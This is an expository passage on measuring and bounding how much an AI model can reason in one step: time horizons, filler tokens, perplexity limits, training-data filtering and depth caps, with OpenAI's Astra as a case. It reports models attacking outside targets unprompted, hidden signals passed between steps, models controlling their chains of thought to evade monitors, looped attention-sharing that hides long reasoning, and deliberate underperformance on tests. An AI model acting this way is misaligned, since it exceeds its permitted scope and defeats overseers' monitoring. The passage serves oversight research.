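A step's size may be easier to check than its kind, for example by comparing what a model can do with what people can do in a given time. Richard Ngo, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams, diagnose patients and write short articles, and a one-month AGI has to found startups and make scientific discoveries. Ngo thought that the systems of the time were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

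The time limit applies only to the person, so a tester can rate a forward pass, a call or a whole team of agents this way. Ngo expected any system that qualifies at 100 times t to be far better than any human at tasks of length t. For example, a model that qualifies at about 17 hours would do a ten-minute job much better than a person could in ten minutes, even though the step is still ten minutes long in human time.

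One commenter objected that an expert's quick answer can depend on months of preparation. He had helped design an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he could immediately list the consequences of using a weaker laser. Ngo replied that the task in that case is a month of research, and the quick answer is only its last second. That is reasonable, but it means someone has to decide when a task begins before measuring how long it takes.

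### Fitting a time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, turned the idea into a measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software and machine learning, which take people between one second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted the curve

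p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The fit supplies β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the shorter tasks and 1 to 4 on the longer ones. The curve that passes through both points has β = 1 (with natural logarithms) and h = 60 minutes, so the odds of success are 60 divided by the task's length in minutes. A real fit uses many tasks and finds the values of β and h that best match all the results.

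Other curves can fit similar data. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by one horizon. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| Chance of success | Task length on METR's curve | Task length with a constant failure rate |
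|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 10% | 9 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 1% | 99 hours | 6.6 hours |

METR's published horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is wide partly because METR had too few long tasks to rule out high values, though METR said it would be surprised if the true figure were above 20 hours.

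*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's plot were doubling every four months by November 2026. At that rate, a model released a year after Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of about 39 hours. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

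Extrapolated horizons may not apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from models' scores on other tests with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on this work, rather than 39 hours.

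### Mathematics without written reasoning

All these horizons describe agents that can write at length, run programs and correct their mistakes. They don't measure how much a model can do before it writes anything down, which matters more to someone worried about hidden plans. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measured this for mathematics.

He used 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school pupils, and most of the others from Hungarian high-school competitions. Each prompt included ten worked examples of the format, and for Anthropic's models he began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to give its result immediately. He then asked Opus 4.5, this time allowing written reasoning, to estimate how long each problem would take the median student who qualifies for the AIME, a selective American high-school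 competition. Finally, he fitted METR's curve.

Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every nine months across successive models. If the trend continues, by around mid-2027 models will be able to do what takes such a student 15 minutes, the shortest limit Saunders suggested for a human worker.

The weakest part of this measurement is that a model supplied the human times. If all the estimates were twice as long as they should be, the true horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that vary with difficulty could also distort the trend. Opus 4.5 might also judge a problem quick for people because it finds the problem easy, which would make human time seem to predict the model's success better than it does. Greenblatt thought the estimates were reasonable but wanted to check them against real students.

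The table sets his result beside METR's figure for the same model.

| | Without written reasoning | With reasoning and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Mostly software and machine learning |
| Person used for comparison | Median AIME qualifier | Professional with about five years' experience |
| Source of human times | Estimates by Opus 4.5 | Mostly timed attempts |
| Unit tested | One immediate answer | A whole agent run |
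| 50% horizon | About 3.5 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |

The second horizon is 83 times as long as the first, but this ratio doesn't measure how much written reasoning helps, because the tasks, the people and the method of timing also differ, and the agent had tools. Greenblatt's set allows a fairer comparison because the problems stay the same. Opus 4.5 got 45% of them right when it had to answer immediately and 91% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

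Even 3.5 minutes casts doubt on the argument that a forward pass is too small for devising a plot. Roger supposed that a person needs minutes to find a complex deceptive plan, and the model can now do a few minutes' worth of school mathematics without visible reasoning. But school mathematics has short, definite answers, and developers train models on a great deal of it. Nobody has measured the equivalent time for planning against an overseer.

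### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Greenblatt also found that immediate answers improve when the prompt is lengthened with text that adds no information. Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when he put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Three hundred words of dummy Latin text worked equally well, and so did repeating the problem. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference, so the improvement was not just a response to a hint to try harder.

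The extra tokens likely help by giving the model more places to work on parts of a problem at the same time. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it could work out 17 × 20 = 340 at one token and 17 × 4 = 68 at another, then add them in a later layer. The filler barely changes the model's opaque serial depth.

Repeating the problem lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 1.3 in models that could benefit. The figure of 3.5 minutes includes this improvement, so without repetition it would be closer to 2.7 minutes. The size of a forward pass in human time therefore depends on the length of its input as well as the number of layers, and measuring it with short prompts may underestimate what it can do with long ones. The effect may be limited, because Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic and he could not tell whether filler helps with anything else. Very long filler also often reduced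 accuracy.

### Why a horizon is not a ceiling

A designer who wants to rule out dangerous thinking in a step needs to know the most the step could do, but a 50% horizon is an average over many tasks and attempts. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. A limit set there would describe neither what the model does reliably nor the longest task it can do. With 80% reliability, it could complete only tasks of up to 27 minutes, yet one reader of METR's results pointed out that it succeeded at about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to 16 hours.

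Unlikely successes matter because a system may take a great many steps. For the agent with a one-hour horizon, METR's curve predicts ten successes in 1,000 attempts at 99-hour tasks, while a constant failure rate predicts practically none. The two curves differ little at an 80% success rate and agree at 50%, so ordinary results cannot easily show which is right about the rare cases. Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure horizons confidently even at a 95% success rate. The average success rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that occasionally succeeds at every long task from one that always succeeds at a few of them. The second is worse for a designer if one of those few is dangerous.

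Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The ten-minute and 15-minute limits in proposals for bounded steps fall within the two-to-30-minute range, where difficulty changes little. Cutting a limit from 30 minutes to three may make people's work much smaller while excluding few of the tasks that a model can do.

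People also work at different speeds. When METR tried some of its own software problems, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the method is much better for tracking progress than for measuring the current size of a step.

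Horizons also vary with the type of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) had workers grade AI on labour-market tasks. Its statistical model estimates that by mid-2024, leading systems succeeded 60% of the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. At an 80% success rate, the task length never exceeded about five minutes during the study. Because success depends so weakly on task length, a small change in the required success rate changes the horizon greatly, so the study tracks success rates instead.

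METR's longer tasks may be hard for reasons other than their length. The blog post *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that the short tasks tend to need little specialist knowledge, while the long ones need a lot. In METR's November 2026 tests, models also did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations the models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a long horizon for writing code and a short one for choosing what to investigate. Whether a step is safe depends on the model's horizon for whatever a plot would require, which might be either kind of work.

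Recall can make a model's time horizon look too long. Before assembling his problem set, Greenblatt tried problems from better-known competitions, including past AIME papers. Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of them correctly without reasoning, and its accuracy had no apparent relation to their difficulty. It had probably memorised many of the answers. A horizon fitted to those results would have been a poor measure of how much thinking the model can do in a forward pass. Excluding such problems gives a better estimate of reasoning, but a designer cannot remove what the model has memorised.

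Weak prompting has the opposite effect, because it makes a model look less able than it is. Developers usually run a model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it take actions and see the results. METR checked whether its own simple scaffolds held models back by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the resampled results for Opus 4.5, which is no clear advantage, and Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% for GPT-5. This is decent evidence that METR had not missed an easy improvement in these two cases.

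Filler tokens are a less comforting example. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, already did measurably better when the prompt repeated the problem, but Greenblatt didn't publish this result until 21 months after the release. Anyone who measured the model's unwritten reasoning in the meantime would probably have underestimated it, even though nothing was deliberately hidden. A model that failed on purpose could make the estimate even lower.

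Tests can therefore set only a lower limit on what a step can do. If a model solves three-minute problems in its forward passes, the claim that they contain less than a minute of human thought is false, at least for mathematics. If it fails at every one-hour problem tested, it might still succeed with a better prompt, a little extra training or an easier problem of the same length. A designer can leave a margin by testing the model in its best subject, allowing many attempts at each task and assuming a horizon several times longer than the one measured, though how large the margin should be is a guess.

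### Perplexity as a yardstick

A measure that doesn't need any human times would avoid many of these difficulties. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published that November. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the actual tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N

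perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, so on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki proposed that developers compare perplexity across companies and adopt shared safety limits based on it and other measurements. They would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, then suggested agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, possibly using perplexity to measure this.

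Perplexity is attractive because it changes smoothly and, unlike many tests, does not run out of hard questions. OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 models, measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Perplexity also describes a much smaller unit than METR's agent runs, because each prediction is the output of one forward pass.

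Human performance is not a useful reference point for perplexity. Even a very small language model predicts the next token better than people do, so a limit set at human level would have ruled out models that could barely write a coherent paragraph. A limit above that level needs other evidence about what models can do there. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Mowshowitz adds that scores are hard to compare between companies because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

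Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December 2026 by publishing his company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool, but explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it describes a model after pretraining, when the model has learned only to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve science problems and write code. He argues that a limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

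OpenAI's own models support the first objection. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that they scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026) used 19 open reasoning models to estimate that capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

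Ivanov also gives an extreme example of gaming the measure. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. Developers could look for less obvious ways to make a strong model predict badly.

Kaplan's remaining objection matters most for bounded steps. A perplexity limit could slow the growth of what a model knows and does in one forward pass, but it could also lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. In the loan experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to pass hidden signals between its steps.

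## Whether a bound on steps can be enforced

A measurable limit on steps is still of little use unless someone imposes it, maintains it and lets others check it. The main bounds differ in who can do this and when.

| Bound | Who sets it, and when | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Length of context | Whoever runs the model, at each call | Records of what each call received |
| Tokens or time | Whoever runs the model, at each call | Records of each reply |
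| Tools and stored memory | Whoever runs the model, when setting up the system | Permissions, network connections and saved files |
| Depth | The developer, before training | The design, if the developer publishes it |
| Knowledge | The developer, before training | The training data, if the developer publishes it, and test results |

Whoever runs a model can remove a cap on context, tokens or tools as easily as they set it. A company that serves its model over the internet can apply these caps to every customer, but not to people who download the model and run it themselves. A downloaded copy keeps the same depth and knowledge because these are part of the model.

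### Context, tokens and tools

A program can enforce a context cap by sending the model no more text than the cap allows, as long as it also controls what passes between calls.

A token budget is equally easy to enforce, but a tight one may make a model harder to supervise because it leaves an overseer less reasoning to read. In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model tried to work out what Astra had done, and it generally did better when Astra's chain of thought was longer.

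Taking a tool away is different from telling a model not to use it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). At the lower rate, Astra would still go after outside targets about 40 times in 10,000 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently with real targets.

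Cutting the connection is a firmer limit, provided the isolation works. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026. OpenAI responded by tightening isolation, pausing jobs that did not meet the new rules, and monitoring all tool use by Astra models, with alerts to staff who can stop a job. Outsiders know about these measures mainly from OpenAI's description.

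Stored memory is harder to check if agents save or exchange internal numbers instead of readable notes. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking the total computation done by any group of agents linked in this way, not just its depth (the longest chain of operations). A thousand linked agents can do a thousand times as much unread work as one, even if the depth barely grows.

### Filtering knowledge out of the training data

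Developers can limit what a model knows by leaving certain texts out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured knowledge of that biology with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics, such as laboratory techniques and the genetics of viruses.

Their filter first searched each training document for terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as risky. The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

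The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models did poorly on the biology questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training. Training a finished model to withhold information is much less durable, and other researchers have typically undone it within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the amount used in the original training, so a well-funded group could presumably teach a filtered model more.

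The filtered models could use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them, as a search tool might. Extra training that disrupts a model's handling of harmful material reduced this problem, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists online retrieval as a limit on what filtering can guarantee. A bound on a model's knowledge therefore also requires bounds on its input and tools.

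Filtering could still help people who want to supervise small steps. A model cannot silently recall a fact that it never learned. It has to look the fact up or receive it in a message, and an overseer can read the search or the message.

Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes this more precise method, which is useful because models can learn from short passages. GPT-2 picked up some French from brief quotations in English pages. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters without medical text but with other biology. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.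 Both gaps grew with model size, which is encouraging because leading models are far larger. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered model did about as well as guessing, while its scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall.

Neither study tested the knowledge that matters most for hidden plans. A developer could probably identify most documents about how companies test and monitor AI and leave them out. Planning skill would be much harder to remove, because models can learn it from stories, histories and computer code. The developer also has to decide before training starts what to remove. Outsiders can check the work of O'Brien and colleagues, who published their models and data. With a closed model, outsiders can only ask it questions, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

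### The dispute over Astra's depth

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used a looped transformer, which reuses some of its layers before producing each token, in its forthcoming model Astra. Kahn reported that former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

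Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the computation graphs of Astra and OpenAI's other frontier models were within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth, meaning the longest chain of dependent operations. In the statement, which the blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes, he neither confirmed nor denied the loops. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of loops to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting worse for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

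OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". It compared monitors that were given only the chain of thought, only the model's actions, or both. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the chain of thought alone and generally from both, but easier from its actions alone. Most of the loss came from shorter chains of thought that left out evidence. In some tests, Astra was harder to monitor even when its chains were as long as Sol's.

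OpenAI also asked models to follow arbitrary rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A chain of thought is less trustworthy when the model can control it this well. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning it needed to write out, so it can probably conceal its reasoning only on tasks it can do without writing. Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, though, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggested that its time horizon under that condition may have grown about tenfold.

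It is unclear whether looping caused any of this. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but this does not settle what explains the shorter chains and the jump in ability without written reasoning. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, attributes the decline partly to better pretraining, which makes models smarter without written reasoning, and partly to models improving at manipulating their own reasoning. He adds that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise.

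Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. OpenAI's last models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as them and still fit Pachocki's statement. Depth in ordinary designs has grown 22% a year, and at that rate such an increase would take about three and a half to five and a half years. Raschka points out that looping adds computation before the next token just as extra layers do, so a larger ordinary model might also write less.

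### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can calculate an open model's depth from its design, using the program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published. According to Sheffield and colleagues, even a consumer AI model can do the calculation. For Astra's depth, outsiders have only one sentence from Pachocki, which compares Astra's unpublished design with that of GPT-4, which OpenAI has never released either.

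Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" for the number of loops, which OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up later. Geiping and colleagues' looped model has such a dial. It rarely ran 64 loops in training but could benefit from that many afterwards.

A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested that companies publish the rough range of depths across their general-purpose models. The range would cover every such model that matches or beats the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that only staff use. Ideally, companies would express each depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated the same way. An outside evaluator could check the figures without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to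 report false statements. Companies would also disclose whether their agents exchange internal states, and publish a policy on how they trade monitorability against performance.

Covering prototypes is sensible, because a company loses less money if it abandons a design before scaling it up. But interviews are a weaker check than a calculation, because they could expose a lie that several people know about but probably not an honest mistake in the count. Outsiders also have limited access for testing. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had three days with Astra before its release and could read its chain of thought on two of them.

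A cap could start from a depth of 17,000, which no open model that reasons in text exceeds. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. But two models with unusually high depth per layer show why a cap might need exceptions. Normalisation routines inflate DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth, and its developer could justify leaving them out of the count by disclosing only how many operations and learned parameters they use. Kimi-K3 is a harder case, because its depth comes from a form of attention that carries a running memory from token to token. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if the developer had reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

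A shallow model trained on a deep model's output might gain abilities that it would not have developed alone. A cap could also miss these abilities, so Sheffield and colleagues want companies to disclose such training.

### Loops that share stored attention states

According to an argument posted online in September 2026, a small number of loops can still allow a long hidden chain of reasoning if the loops share the attention results they store for earlier tokens.

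A looped model can save memory by reusing storage between rounds. Suppose it runs ten rounds per token but can store only five sets of results. Round 6 overwrites what round 1 stored, round 7 overwrites what round 2 stored, and so on. When the model starts on the next token, its first round reads what round 6 stored for the previous one. Each token therefore extends the chain of dependent rounds by about five. After 1,000 tokens, the chain is about 5,000 rounds long, although no token received more than ten. None of that reasoning has to pass through the text.

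Geiping and colleagues described this kind of sharing as an option for their model, but there is no public evidence that Astra uses it. Pachocki's statement rules out sharing on this scale only if he meant the longest chain between readable tokens over a whole reply, rather than the work done on a single token. A disclosure rule would have to require the figure for the whole reply.

### More skill at the same depth

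Depth has practical advantages as a target for rules because developers settle it before they spend money on training, others can calculate it from the design, and ordinary further training does not change it. The most worrying designs are also easy to identify, because long reasoning in internal numbers increases depth by far more than any disagreement over how to count it.

However, developers can fit more skill into a fixed depth each year. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Yet it appears to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head", as Greenblatt wrote in a post that Semafor quoted. So a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed both Astra and the decline in monitorability that OpenAI found.

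Researchers disagree widely about how low a cap would have to be. Fabien Roger once proposed that a model relies mainly on text if no hidden chain exceeds 100,000 serial operations. By his count, GPT-3 could run its whole forward pass 250 times before each token and stay within that limit. Geoffrey Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the circuit complexity experts he had consulted so far thought a depth bound was useful only if it was very low. He called a bound in the hundreds, apparently of layers, "a fake bound".

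*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a tentative estimate that supports Irving. By this estimate, a model with 1.3 times as many layers could, without written reasoning, do tasks that take humans twice as long, and a model with twice as many layers could do tasks that take them about six times as long. Extra loops probably add less than extra layers, but even a modest increase in depth might matter.

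A limit could instead apply to what models can do without writing anything down. This is closer to the real concern, but developers learn whether a model exceeds the limit only after training it, and the result depends on the testers' methods. Testers will underestimate the model if they put in too little effort, but they can teach it new abilities if they train it heavily on the test tasks. Redwood Research suggests measuring how much a new design improves what a model can do without writing, compared with how much it improves the model's abilities overall.

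A participant in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a discussion of reasoning in internal numbers, proposes commitments on both architecture and measured monitorability, because tests alone would make models look safer than they are. Combining the two makes sense because a depth cap can rule out designs in which unread reasoning continues for millions of operations, and tests can catch models like Astra that stay under the cap.

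### What a bound costs

Developers are more likely to keep a bound if it takes little computation and barely reduces performance. Filtering the training data used less than 1% of the computation, with no measured loss of performance elsewhere. Taking away tools can reduce performance far more. Without a code workspace, GPT-5 failed almost completely at comparing pairs of entries.

Estimates of the benefit of looping vary. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation. A comment quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes a more modest gain, in which running a block of layers twice made a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. At that ratio, a developer would need 10 trillion parameters without looping to match a looped model with 7.25 trillion. Looping may also protect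 a company's investment, since Kahn notes that rivals find it harder to copy a model's abilities when part of its reasoning never appears as text.

Developers may not gain much from long loops yet. An AI-written summary of the literature in the same post describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters that averaged 32 loops, while the largest looped model it lists, with 20 billion, used two. A cap that allowed a few loops might therefore take little away from developers today. It would take away much more if someone learned to use hundreds of loops efficiently, which is also when the cap would be most needed.

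Competition makes it harder for one company to keep a bound alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Peter Wildeford, of the think tank AI Policy Network, gave a practical reason for such a standard: investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

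The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers voluntarily publish the results of monitorability tests. OpenAI published poor results for Astra but still released the model because it judged Astra better aligned than its predecessor. The company says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not define the limit when it released Astra.

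Pachocki wants widely mandated safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Such a body could probably enforce a cap on depth sooner than a standard for monitorability, because researchers have published definitions of depth and a way to calculate it. But the body would need the models' unpublished designs, or help from employees who know them.
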